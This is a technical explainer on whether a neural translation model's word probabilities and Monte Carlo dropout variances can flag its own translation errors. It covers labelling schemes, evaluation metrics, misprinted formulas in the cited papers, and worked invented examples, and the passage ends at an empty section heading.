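# Can a neural translation model's own uncertainty flag its mistakes? Word probability and dropout variance compared

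## How a translation model scores its words, and how error flags are judged

Neural machine translation uses an artificial neural network, trained on large collections of sentences paired with their translations, to translate text. Its output usually reads smoothly, even where it contains errors. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) warn in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* that such a system can mislead users with fluent sentences whose meaning differs from the original.

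The network computes a probability for every word it writes, and a low probability might mark a mistake. An unstable probability might mark one too. To measure instability, researchers use Monte Carlo dropout, running the network several times with random parts switched off and recording how much the probability varies. To judge whether either signal picks out the wrong words, we need to know how the network computes the probabilities and how people decide that a word is wrong.

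### Writing one token at a time

In the usual design, an encoder turns the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder uses them to write the translation from left to right, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Pieces of words are the most popular choice, according to *Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a review of the field.

At each step the decoder computes a raw score $a_i$ for every entry in its vocabulary of K tokens. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of *Neural Machine Translation with Gumbel-Greedy Decoding* (2017):

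$$\text{softmax}(a)_i = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(a_j)}$$

The results are all positive and add up to one. The system picks a token, adds it to the translation and repeats the procedure, with the new token now part of what the next step depends on. The probability of a whole translation y of length T, given the source x, is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

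Each factor is the word probability of one token, meaning its probability given the source and the tokens before it. If the model makes an early mistake, it scores every later token as a continuation of that mistake.

An invented example will serve for the rest of this section. The German sentence "Sie legte die Akte auf die Bank vor dem Gericht" means that she put the file on the bench outside the court. But *Bank* can also mean a bank, and *Gericht* can also mean a dish. Suppose a model writes "She laid the file on the bank before the dish", with these word probabilities:

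| She | laid | the | file | on | the | bank | before | the | dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The word probabilities multiply to about 0.001. Long sentences get tiny probabilities even when they are good, so sentence-level scores usually average the logarithms of the word probabilities instead. Here that average corresponds to a probability of 0.5 per token.

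A model does not always write the most probable token at each step, because a slightly less probable token can lead to a more probable sentence. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) describes beam search, a common way to look for such sentences. The decoder keeps a small number of partial translations, extends each with every word in the vocabulary, and discards all but the most probable few. A translation is complete once it receives an end-of-sentence symbol. In the paper's experiments, keeping only one partial translation at each step worked well, and keeping two gave most of the benefit of beam search.

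The product formula also applies to tokens the model did not choose itself. In force-decoding, a researcher feeds the model a finished translation, which can come from a human or another system, and records the probability the model gives each token in turn. This also makes repeated scoring faster, since Fomicheva and colleagues note that rescoring an existing translation takes less time than generating new ones.

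Word-level tests need the model to score a fixed translation, because the human labels apply only to that exact text. But a model may give odd probabilities to a sentence simply because it would never have produced that sentence. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, avoided this problem by scoring each translation with the model that had produced it, given the same input.

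### Predicting quality without a reference

Quality estimation is the task of predicting how good a translation is without a correct translation to compare it with. Sentence-level estimation gives the whole translation one score, while word-level estimation marks each word that seems wrong. A publisher could use the sentence scores to decide which translations need a human editor, and the editor could use the marked words to find likely errors.

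The standard method trains a second model on translations that people have already rated or corrected. Such data exist for few languages and subjects. A signal from the translation model itself is a by-product of translating, so it requires neither labelled data nor a second model. Fomicheva and colleagues state the underlying assumption that a decoder tends to assign higher confidence to its good translations than to its bad ones.

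Using a translation model's own probabilities to flag errors requires access to the model's internals, which rules out many commercial services. It also requires a cutoff for turning probabilities into flags, which is hard to choose well without at least a few labelled examples.

The idea is older than neural translation. Ueffing, Macherey and Ney (2003), in *Confidence Measures for Statistical Machine Translation*, worked with systems that produced many candidate translations, each with a probability. To score a word, they added up the probabilities of all the candidates that contained it in the same position, or as the translation of the same source words. Ueffing and Ney (2007), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, developed several more versions, some of which needed no access to the translation system. Raybaud, Lavecchia and colleagues (2009), in *New Confidence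 Measures for Statistical Machine Translation*, labelled the words of 819 machine-translated sentences by hand and tested measures based on which words tend to occur together. The older sums over candidates measured whether a word recurs across different versions of the whole sentence, whereas a neural model's word probability depends only on the source and the words before it.

### Where the "wrong word" labels come from

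The easiest way to label words is to compare the output with a human reference translation and count every mismatch as an error. Suppose the reference for the German example is "She put the file on the bench outside the court". Four of the model's ten tokens, "laid", "bank", "before" and "dish", don't match it, but only "bank" and "dish" are mistakes. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) describes the set of correct answers for a translation as "large and usually unknown", and a reference is only one of them.

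Ueffing and Ney measured how much the share of words counted as correct depends on the matching rule. They used English machine translations of Spanish speeches from the European Parliament, with two reference translations for each sentence. When they compared each translation with the nearer reference, 69.8% of the words counted as correct. For the same translations, the figure rose to 76.5% when they accepted a match with either reference, and to 81.5% when they also ignored word order.

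Post-editing brings the comparison closer to the actual output. A translator corrects the machine's text, and software aligns the two versions. *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual labeling scheme, used in its multilingual dataset of the same name. Words the translator kept get the label OK, and words the translator deleted or replaced get BAD. The gaps between words also get labels, with BAD wherever the translator inserted something. *OpenKiwi* (2019), which presents a widely used quality estimation package, follows the same scheme.

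But an edit does not always correct an error. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) inspected post-edits by hand and found that editors had changed translations that were already adequate and fluent. The amount of editing can also be a poor measure of how bad a translation is. In one Chinese translation in the MLQE-PE dataset, a man in a cage enjoys rubbing a rusted pub, where the English had rusted bars. Raters gave it 33 out of 100, although it needed only a small repair. Another Chinese translation, faithful but literal, scored 73, yet its editor made so many changes that the number of edits equalled the length of the sentence.

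Changes in word order also cause labelling problems. In *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021) cite a Romanian sentence translated as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". The post-editor moved the date to the front, but the alignment software had no operation for moving words, so every token was labelled BAD.

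Alternatively, people can mark the errors directly. For the same Serbian sentence, a majority of three annotators marked only "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal". Across the Romanian–English test set, direct marking labelled 13% of the translated words as wrong, compared with 22% for labels from post-edits of the same translations. For Estonian–English, the figures were 18% and 26%.

In a more elaborate scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professionals mark each error span with a category and a severity. *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023), an entry in a public quality-estimation competition, calculates a sentence's score from these marks as one minus the ratio of total penalties to tokens. The penalty is 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. Competitors had to predict that score and an OK or BAD label for every word. However, *Correct Me If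 You Can* points out that an annotator can't highlight a missing word.

People also disagree about which words are wrong. In the Eval4NLP data, agreement between annotators on the translated words ranged from 0.45 to 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fomicheva and colleagues cite 0.25 to 0.34 for detailed MQM annotation. Post-editors can differ even more. Sarti and colleagues compared six professionals who had corrected the same Italian translations and six who had corrected the same Dutch ones. The share of tokens each editor changed ranged from 6% to 22% in Italian and from 7% to 34% in Dutch. In a question about why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps, the machine translated the idiom literally, as an extra jump. One editor substituted an Italian idiom about somersaults, while another rewrote most of the sentence and changed "people"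 to "iPhone users". To match the second editor's labels, a signal would have had to flag many words that were not errors.

### Scoring the flags

Ranking the ten tokens of the German example from least to most probable shows how researchers grade a signal. The order is "laid", "dish", "before", "bank", "file", "She", "on", and the three instances of "the". The two real errors, "dish" and "bank", rank second and fourth.

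Most of the grading uses precision, the share of flagged tokens that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong tokens that are flagged. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each wrong token going down the list. At "dish", one of two tokens is wrong, and at "bank", two of four are, so the average precision is 0.50.

F1 combines precision P and recall R at a given cutoff as 2PR/(P + R). Best F1 is the highest F1 at any cutoff. Here, flagging the first four tokens gives the best F1, 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Because the evaluator chooses this cutoff using the labels, best F1 somewhat overstates how well a signal would perform in everyday use.

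AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong token ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Two wrong tokens and eight right ones make 16 pairs. "Dish" ranks as more suspicious than seven of the right tokens, and "bank" ranks as more suspicious than six, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is −0.45 between the ten word probabilities and the labels (1 for wrong, 0 for right), negative because wrong words tend to have lower probabilities. Researchers more often use it at sentence level, to compare one score per sentence with human ratings.

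Now grade the same ten probabilities against the mismatches with the reference, so that "laid" and "before" count as wrong too:

| Measure | Two real errors | Four mismatches | Random signal, large dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.50 | 1.00 | s |
| Best F1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2s/(1 + s) |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.45 | −0.87 | 0 |

(s = the share of wrong tokens in the dataset)

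In this example, a mediocre signal becomes a nearly perfect one. The example is contrived, but the mechanism is plausible. When several words would be good translations, the model splits its probability among them, and a human translator is likely to have chosen a different word from the model's. Word probability may therefore predict edits better than it finds errors.

The last column shows why scores from different datasets aren't comparable. If the tokens are in random order, the expected share of wrong tokens at any depth in the list equals their overall share, s, and in a long list average precision is close to s. In a list of only ten, an error that lands near the top by chance raises the score a lot. With two errors, the expected value is about 0.37, so the 0.50 above is less impressive than it looks. For best F1, a random signal can do little better than flagging every token, which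 gives a recall of 1 and a precision of s.

Sarti and colleagues report the random scores for their three datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Average precision | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivEMT | post-edits | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| WMT24 | marked error spans | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| QE4PE | post-edits, six editors per language | 0.17 | 0.27 |

An average precision of 0.30 would be worse than chance on DivEMT but six times chance on WMT24. The datasets differ in their translation models as well as their labels, so the difference in chance levels can't be attributed to labelling alone.

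AUROC does not have this problem. Ueffing and Ney chose the underlying curve partly because it does not depend on the share of errors, so results from different datasets can be compared. For the same reason, a detector can score well when errors are rare even if most of its flags are false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tokens are wrong, and a cutoff catches 80% of the wrong tokens while flagging only 10% of the right ones. That is a strong result on the curve, but only 40 of the 135 flagged tokens would be real errors, so about 70% of the flags would be false alarms.

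A Pearson correlation of zero always means no linear relationship, but the size of the correlation depends on how much translation quality varies. Fomicheva and colleagues found much lower correlations for English–German than for Romanian–English. They attributed this mainly to nearly all the English–German translations being good, which left little variation in quality for any signal to track.

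## The signals and what each can measure

The ten word probabilities in the German example came from one ordinary run of the model, which also gives surprisal and output entropy. Repeated runs with dropout add averages and variances. The literature on these variances is confusing because three studies each report a "variance" of a different quantity.

### One ordinary pass

Let $p_t$ stand for the word probability $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ of the token at position t. Surprisal is its negative logarithm:

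$$s_t = -\log p_t$$

With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.95 has a surprisal of 0.05, and a token with a probability of 0.02 has a surprisal of 3.9. Ranking tokens from lowest to highest probability gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest surprisal, so the two signals have the same average precision, best F1 and AUROC. They are no longer equivalent after averaging or taking the variance, because a fall in probability from 0.02 to 0.01 raises surprisal as much as a fall from 0.80 to 0.40, although the second fall is forty times larger.

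Output entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary V at one step:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\log p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token has an equal share. Fomicheva and colleagues expect a token to be right when a few vocabulary entries hold most of the probability, and expect poor quality when the distribution is nearly flat.

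Entropy at a position does not depend on which token the model writes there. If a researcher replaced "dish" with "sofa" in the German example and force-decoded the result, the word probability at that position would drop sharply, but the entropy there would stay the same. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) relates entropy to the chance of an error at this position, and the token's own log-probability to the chance that this particular token is an error.

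Token probability and entropy can disagree. Suppose a written token has a probability of 0.30. If one other token has the remaining 0.70, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If seven other tokens have 0.10 each, it is 2.85 bits. Entropy makes the second case look worse, even though the seven alternatives may all be synonyms and, in the first case, the model gave another token more than twice the probability of the written one.

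For a whole sentence, Fomicheva and colleagues average the log-probabilities of its T tokens and name the result TP:

$$\text{TP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t$$

TP is always negative or zero, and values nearer zero mean a more probable translation. The German example has a TP of −0.69, the logarithm of 0.5. Sent-Std is the standard deviation of the log-probabilities within a sentence. It distinguishes a sentence whose words are about equally probable from one that mixes very probable words with very improbable ones, since the two can have the same average. Sent-Std measures variation across different words in one pass, while the dropout variances below measure variation in the same word, or the same sentence, across many passes.

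### Repeated passes with dropout

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, it sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, which makes the network less likely to fit its training examples too closely. It is normally turned off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on during prediction and called this Monte Carlo (MC) dropout. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining to use it.

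Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Back-Translation with Uncertainty-based Confidence Estimation*, applied it to translation. They wanted to give less weight to the bad sentences in machine-translated training data. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Translate the sentence in the ordinary way, with dropout off, and keep the translation.
2. Switch off a random selection of the network's units.
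3. Force-decode the saved translation with this thinned network and record the probability of every token.
4. Restore the units, draw a new random selection and score the same translation again, until there are K sets of probabilities.
5. Compute the mean and the variance of each token's K probabilities.

Each scoring run is a stochastic forward pass. Because the source and the translation stay fixed, any change in a token's probability comes from the missing units alone. With $p_t^{(k)}$ for the probability in pass k, the expected probability and the probability variance are:

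$$m_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_t^{(k)}, \qquad \text{Var}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_t^{(k)}\right)^2 - m_t^2$$

Wang and colleagues assume that a confident model gives a prediction a high expected probability and a low variance. They define four confidence measures:

$$\text{PTP} = p_t, \qquad \text{EXP} = m_t$$

$$\text{VAR} = (1 - \text{Var}_t)^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{CEV} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}_t}{m_t}\right)^{\beta}$$

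PTP is the ordinary word probability, computed without dropout. VAR subtracts the variance from one to get a confidence score, and CEV does the same with the variance-to-mean ratio. The exponents α and β widen the gap between high and low confidence. They affect training when the scores are used as weights, but they cannot change how VAR or CEV ranks words. Wang and colleagues got their best results with both exponents set to 2.

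Sarti and colleagues also score single tokens, but they take logarithms before anything else. Their two dropout signals are the mean surprisal and the surprisal variance:

$$\bar{s}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log p_t^{(k)}, \qquad \text{Var}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(-\log p_t^{(k)} - \bar{s}_t\right)^2$$

Fomicheva and colleagues work with whole sentences. They compute TP in each pass, then take its mean (D-TP) and its variance (D-Var):

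$$\text{D-TP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{TP}^{(k)}, \qquad \text{D-Var} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\text{TP}^{(k)}\right)^2 - \text{D-TP}^2$$

| | Wang and colleagues | Fomicheva and colleagues | Sarti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Unit scored | word and sentence | sentence | token |
| Variance of | probability | average log-probability | surprisal |
| Name of the variance score | VAR | D-Var | Surprisal MCD VAR |

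A single bad word can have little effect on a sentence score. If the surprisals of a translation's tokens vary independently, D-Var equals the sum of their variances divided by T². A ten-token translation with nine steady tokens and one unstable token whose surprisal variance is 0.20 would have a D-Var of only about 0.002.

The sentence-level formulas of Wang and colleagues have a different weakness. As printed, they use the probability of the whole sentence and do not correct for length. The German example has a sentence probability of about 0.001, so PTP would be 0.001. A probability with a mean that small can hardly vary in absolute terms, so VAR could not fall below 0.998. Malinin and Gales observe that earlier work corrected for length inconsistently, and they found that the correction matters.

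Fomicheva and colleagues also used dropout to generate a new translation with each thinned network, rather than rescore a saved one, and then measured how similar the translations were. This score (D-Lex-Sim) compares wording, so it can be calculated without the variance of any probability.

### How many passes, and at what cost

Estimating a variance accurately takes more passes than estimating a mean. If a token's probability followed a bell curve across passes, a variance estimate from 10 passes would typically be off by about 47%, and one from 30 passes by about 26%. That is a lot of noise for ranking single words. Fomicheva and colleagues saw very little improvement beyond 10 passes, but they were scoring whole sentences.

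Computation grows with the number of passes. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, estimates that sampling multiplies it by 20 to 100. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run at the same time, so the user waits no longer than for an ordinary prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a system with limited resources may not have enough hardware to do this.

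Applying dropout while the model generates the translation would be very slow, which is one reason Wang and colleagues apply it only after the translation is complete. A modern network can score all the tokens of a finished translation in parallel. D-Lex-Sim lacks this advantage because every pass must produce a new translation.

Dropout variance cannot be measured for some models. Sarti and colleagues could not apply the method to Aya23, a large language model with 35 billion parameters, citing the amount of computation required and the lack of dropout in the model's layers.

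### Two kinds of uncertainty

A low word probability can have two causes. One is data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. *Legte* in the German example could become "put" or "laid", and the model would still split its probability between them after more training. The other is knowledge uncertainty, also called epistemic or model uncertainty, which more training data could reduce. For example, the training data may have too few examples for the model to determine whether *Bank* means a bench or a bank in this sentence.

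Word probability falls in both cases. The hope behind Monte Carlo dropout is that the variance rises only in the second.

Malinin and Gales give a formula that separates the two. Let $P_k$ be the distribution over the whole vocabulary in pass k, and $\bar{P}$ the average of these distributions. Then:

$$\underbrace{H[\bar{P}]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H[P_k]}_{\text{data}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{knowledge}}$$

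The last term, knowledge uncertainty, is the mutual information between the prediction and the model's weights. It measures how much the passes disagree. If every pass gives "put" and "laid" a probability of 0.5 each, the average distribution and each single pass have an entropy of 1 bit, so knowledge uncertainty is zero. If half the passes instead give "bench" 0.9 and "bank" 0.1, and the other half reverse the figures, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each pass has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are knowledge uncertainty.

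Probability variance also separates these two cases. It is 0 for "laid" and 0.16 for "bank", although both have an expected probability of 0.5. For this purpose it can replace mutual information and takes less computation, but it depends only on the probability of the token in the text. If "bank" had a probability of 0.30 in every pass while the other 0.70 shifted between "bench" and "shore", the variance would be zero but the mutual information would not. Malinin and Gales class the variance scores of 2019 and 2020 as heuristic measures, partly because they are based on only the single best translation.

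### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

The claim that dropout variance reflects knowledge uncertainty rests on a Bayesian argument. Training normally ends with one fixed set of weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. A Bayesian treatment keeps every possible set of weights θ in play, each with a probability that depends on how well it accounts for the training data D. The prediction is then an average over all of them:

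$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

The plausible sets of weights give similar predictions when the training data leave little doubt about the output, but their predictions diverge when the data are sparse.

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network, but Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout already approximates it. Each random selection of dropped units gives a different set of weights. In their derivation, dropout training brings the distribution of these thinned networks as close as possible to the correct Bayesian distribution for a known statistical model, the deep Gaussian process. Running the network K times then draws K samples from the approximate distribution.

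They also explained that the ordinary probability is a poor guide to confidence because a softmax can turn an arbitrary guess about unfamiliar input into a probability close to 1. To illustrate the general problem, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then had them extrapolate far beyond the data. With dropout off, the network produced a senseless value with no indication of uncertainty. Turning dropout on did not correct the prediction, but the passes spread widely around it, a sign that it was unreliable.

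### Objections to the Bayesian reading

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that the spread has little to do with the uncertainty the data leave. A Bayesian distribution over weights should cover a continuous range of values, but dropout covers only the trained weights and versions of them with some entries set to zero. In one experiment, they used dropout to fit noisy data generated from a known function with ten weights. None of the 1,024 versions dropout could produce matched the true function, so the approximation gave that function a probability of zero. Approximations that used bell curves over the weights did not have this problem.

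Their more practical objection concerns the dropout rate, the share of units that the software switches off. The user chooses this rate, usually to improve accuracy, and training adjusts the weights but not the rate. At a rate of zero, every pass is identical and the variance is zero, however little the network has learned. Wang and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 for their smaller model and 0.3 for their larger one, so even within their study the same variance may not mean the same thing for both models.

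*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* adds that several papers have found methods that outperform Monte Carlo dropout, and cites Osband's claim that dropout cannot capture every type of uncertainty.

Despite these objections, the variance might still flag mistakes. It only has to be higher for wrong words than for right ones, and even a poor approximation of the Bayesian variance might achieve that. The objections do undermine the inference that a model with low variance has enough knowledge, but that inference would be unsafe even with an exact Bayesian calculation. Le Folgoc and colleagues divide prediction error into uncertainty within the model and a mismatch between the model and the world, and variance over the weights reflects only the first part. If the training data consistently contain the same mistranslation, every plausible set of weights will reproduce it.

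### Why an improbable word has a small variance

Probability variance also has a problem that is purely arithmetical. A probability p lies between 0 and 1, so p² is never larger than p. The mean of the squares is therefore never larger than the mean m, and it follows that:

$$\text{Var}(p) = \overline{p^2} - m^2 \;\le\; m - m^2 = m(1-m)$$

The variance can be at most 0.25 for a word with a mean probability of 0.5, 0.0196 for a mean of 0.02, and just under 0.001 for a mean of 0.001. A word that gets a very low probability in every pass must therefore have a small variance, and its VAR score will mark it as safe.

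Wang and colleagues use a looser limit, that the variance cannot exceed the mean, to show that CEV stays between 0 and 1. The tighter limit also implies that VAR with α = 2 cannot fall below 0.75², or about 0.56, and that CEV cannot fall below $m^{\beta}$. A word with a high expected probability therefore always receives a fairly high CEV confidence.

Actual variances are usually far below the ceiling, so it helps to look at a more realistic pattern. Suppose that the standard deviation of a word's probability is always half its mean:

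| Mean probability | Probability variance | Variance-to-mean ratio | Variance divided by mean squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The two words are equally unstable relative to their mean probabilities, but the second word's variance is 625 times smaller. Dividing the variance by the mean, as CEV does, reduces the gap to a factor of 25, and dividing by the square of the mean removes it.

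Surprisal variance comes close to this last quantity. When p stays near its mean, a straight line approximates the logarithm well:

$$-\log p \;\approx\; -\log m - \frac{p-m}{m}$$

The term log m is a constant and adds nothing to the variance, which leaves:

$$\text{Var}(-\log p) \;\approx\; \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{m^2}$$

The approximation is accurate for small fluctuations and too low for large ones. In both cases, surprisal variance measures instability relative to the word's probability, so it does not shrink just because the word is improbable.

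A drawback of surprisal variance is that it has no upper limit, so a single pass with a tiny probability can dominate it. For example, five passes with probabilities of 0.02, 0.005, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.025 give a surprisal variance of 0.53. If the second probability were 0.0005 instead, the surprisal variance would rise to 2.44, while the probability variance would only rise from 0.00015 to 0.00018. With only 10 passes per word, one unlucky selection of dropped units could push a word to the top of the list.

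### Five invented words

An invented example shows how the signals diverge. Each of five words has gone through five stochastic passes:

| Word | Probability in each pass |
|---|---|
| A, right | 0.95, 0.96, 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 |
| B, wrong | 0.90, 0.40, 0.85, 0.30, 0.80 |
| C, right, with several good synonyms | 0.30, 0.32, 0.28, 0.31, 0.29 |
| D, wrong | 0.02, 0.005, 0.04, 0.01, 0.025 |
| E, wrong | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 |

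The formulas above give these values:

| Word | Expected probability | Mean surprisal | Probability variance | Variance-to-mean ratio | Surprisal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| B, wrong | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.062 | 0.095 | 0.20 |
| C, right | 0.30 | 1.21 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.002 |
| D, wrong | 0.02 | 4.14 | 0.00015 | 0.0075 | 0.53 |
| E, wrong | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

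Expected probability easily flags D, but it is lower for C than for B, so any cutoff low enough to avoid flagging C also misses B. Mean surprisal has the same problem. C shares its probability with good synonyms, and an average over passes cannot distinguish this from uncertainty about the meaning.

Probability variance flags B, whose probability ranges from 0.30 to 0.90. But it ranks C above D, even though D's probability varies eightfold between passes and C's hardly changes. This is the arithmetical problem again, since D's probabilities are so small that even large relative changes produce little variance.

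The variance-to-mean ratio and surprisal variance both rank B and D as more suspect than the two correct words, but the ratio puts B first and surprisal variance puts D first. A measure can also rank words well even when its scores differ very little. With β = 2, CEV is 0.82 for B, 0.985 for D and 0.999 for C. Ranking the words by CEV would flag D, but using CEV as a weight in training would treat D as almost fully reliable.

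Every signal ranks E as the safest word. The model gives it a high probability, and dropping units doesn't change that, as might happen if the same mistake appeared many times in the training data. More dropout passes would not help flag it.

The example also makes the relative measures look better than they are, because both of its right words are steady, and right words in real translations may not be. Suppose that "laid", with an ordinary probability of 0.10, had scored 0.10, 0.03, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.12. Its surprisal variance would be 0.45, more than double that of B, and its variance-to-mean ratio of 0.036 would exceed that of D. Both signals would wrongly flag a good translation. Only tests on real translations can establish how often right words behave like C and how often they behave like this "laid".

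### Two printed formulas that do not match their descriptions

Fomicheva and colleagues combine their dropout mean and variance in a score named D-Combo:

$$\text{D-Combo} = 1 - \frac{\text{D-TP}}{\text{D-Var}}$$

They note that Wang and colleagues had already used the same measures, but D-Combo divides the mean by the variance, whereas Wang and colleagues' CEV divides the variance by the mean. D-Combo also uses average log-probabilities, which are negative, so the minus sign in its formula acts as a plus. A translation with a D-TP of −0.5 and a D-Var of 0.01 has a D-Combo of 51, whereas CEV always lies between 0 and 1.

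The printed formula also moves the score in opposite directions for two changes that should both count against a translation. The score rises to 101 if the translation becomes less probable, with a D-TP of −1, but falls to 11 if it instead becomes less stable, with a D-Var of 0.05.

Fomicheva and colleagues report that the measures that worked best for Wang and colleagues did poorly at predicting translation quality. That comparison fails for CEV because Fomicheva and colleagues tested a different formula. It is only approximate for VAR, since their D-Var is the variance of an average log-probability and VAR uses the variance of a probability.

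The other misprint is in the work of Sarti and colleagues. Their formula for surprisal variance, in the notation used here, reads:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(-\log p_t^{(k)} - \bar{s}_t\right)$$

The variance formula omits the square, so the deviations from the mean cancel out and the result is zero for every word. The omission is in both the May 2025 preprint and the published version of November 2025. The sentence introducing the formula adds to the confusion because it refers to the variance of "predictive probabilities", while the formula uses their logarithms.

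The values that Sarti and colleagues print show that the software computed surprisal variance. For the Italian sentence about installing Google Maps, they give 0.59 for "sal", the first piece of the word for "jump", and 0.41 for "devono" ("must"). Both values are above zero, so the software squared the deviations. They must also come from the logarithms, because the variance of a probability can never exceed 0.25, or 0.28 if the software divides by nine instead of ten. The results therefore don't test the probability variance behind VAR.

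## Case studies: single translations examined word by word

Wang and colleagues end their experiments by scoring one translated sentence from their English–German task with all four of their measures. PTP (the word probability) and EXP (its average over dropout passes) failed to give low confidence to the wrong words. VAR and CEV, which use the variance, did better.

The sentence and its scores appear only in an image, and the article's text does not identify the wrong words, so the written claim cannot be checked from the text alone.

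With the exponent set to 2, VAR falls to 0.9 only when the variance reaches about 0.05. For that to happen, a word's expected probability must be between roughly 0.05 and 0.95, and its probability must vary widely between passes, for example near 0.40 in half of them and near 0.85 in the other half. If VAR visibly marked the wrong words, they probably had fairly high average probabilities that varied widely between passes, like word B in the earlier table of invented words.

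"Low confidence" is also ambiguous here. PTP can take any value from 0 to 1, but VAR can't fall below 0.56, so a low VAR score can only mean low compared with the other words. PTP should be judged relative to the other words too. If a wrong word had a probability of 0.60 and every right word had at least 0.80, the wrong word's PTP would not look low, but it would still be the lowest in the sentence and mark that word as the most suspicious. The text does not give PTP's ranking of the wrong words.

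Wang and colleagues do identify some wrong words in a diagram of their training method. The diagram includes a machine-written English sentence with the errors "hold", "talks" and "and". A second model, learning from this sentence, gives the three words high attention weights, so they strongly influence its output. Multiplying each word's weight by its confidence score reduces that influence. But the diagram has only one set of confidence scores, so it doesn't show whether probability or variance works better.

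### A confident mistranslation from Chinese

*Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) contains a clearer case of a probable mistake. The Chinese sentence says that Zhang Yan, who plays Elisa, is a national first-class actor, a professional rank in China. The model wrote "zhang yan, a figure who loves to play, is a national class actor". Lu and colleagues treat both descriptions of her as mistranslations. The shading in their figure shows that the model gave both high probabilities, but they don't print the values.

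The Chinese spelling of "Elisa" begins with the character for "love", and the next word means a person who plays a role. The model probably translated part of the name as if it were an ordinary word. Once it had written "a figure who loves to", the verb "play" was a natural continuation, because the source contains a word for playing. A high probability for "play" is therefore weak evidence of how certain the model was when it first went wrong.

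The second phrase is a less convincing example of failure. "A", "national" and "actor" would all belong in a good translation, and the error is the missing "first". The model's high probability for "actor" was appropriate, even though the annotators would mark the phrase containing it as wrong.

Lu and colleagues compare word probability with a confidence score of their own, which the model learns during training. A small additional network reads the decoder's internal state at each step and outputs a number c between 0 and 1. The training software then mixes the model's prediction p with the correct answer y:

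$$p' = c\,p + (1-c)\,y$$

A lower c improves the prediction by revealing more of the answer, but it also increases the penalty, −λ log c, that is added to the training loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce). With λ = 1, a correct token to which the model gives a probability of 0.10 has a loss of 2.30 without help. Setting c = 0.5 raises the mixed probability to 0.55 and lowers the loss, including the penalty, to 1.29. For a token that already has a probability of 0.90, the same help would raise the loss from 0.11 to 0.74. Training therefore lowers c where the model tends to miss the correct token and raises it elsewhere. When the model later translates new text, there is no answer to reveal, and c serves as the confidence score.

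On the Zhang Yan sentence, the learned score was low for "a figure who loves to play", and Lu and colleagues report that it also indicated uncertainty about "a national class actor". The network that produces the score uses the lower layers of the same decoder, and those layers evidently contained some sign of a problem that the final probabilities did not show. Dropout might have revealed the problem too, but the example includes no dropout scores, so it supports only the first half of the 2019 claim, that wrong words can have high probabilities.

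### Two translations with the same average

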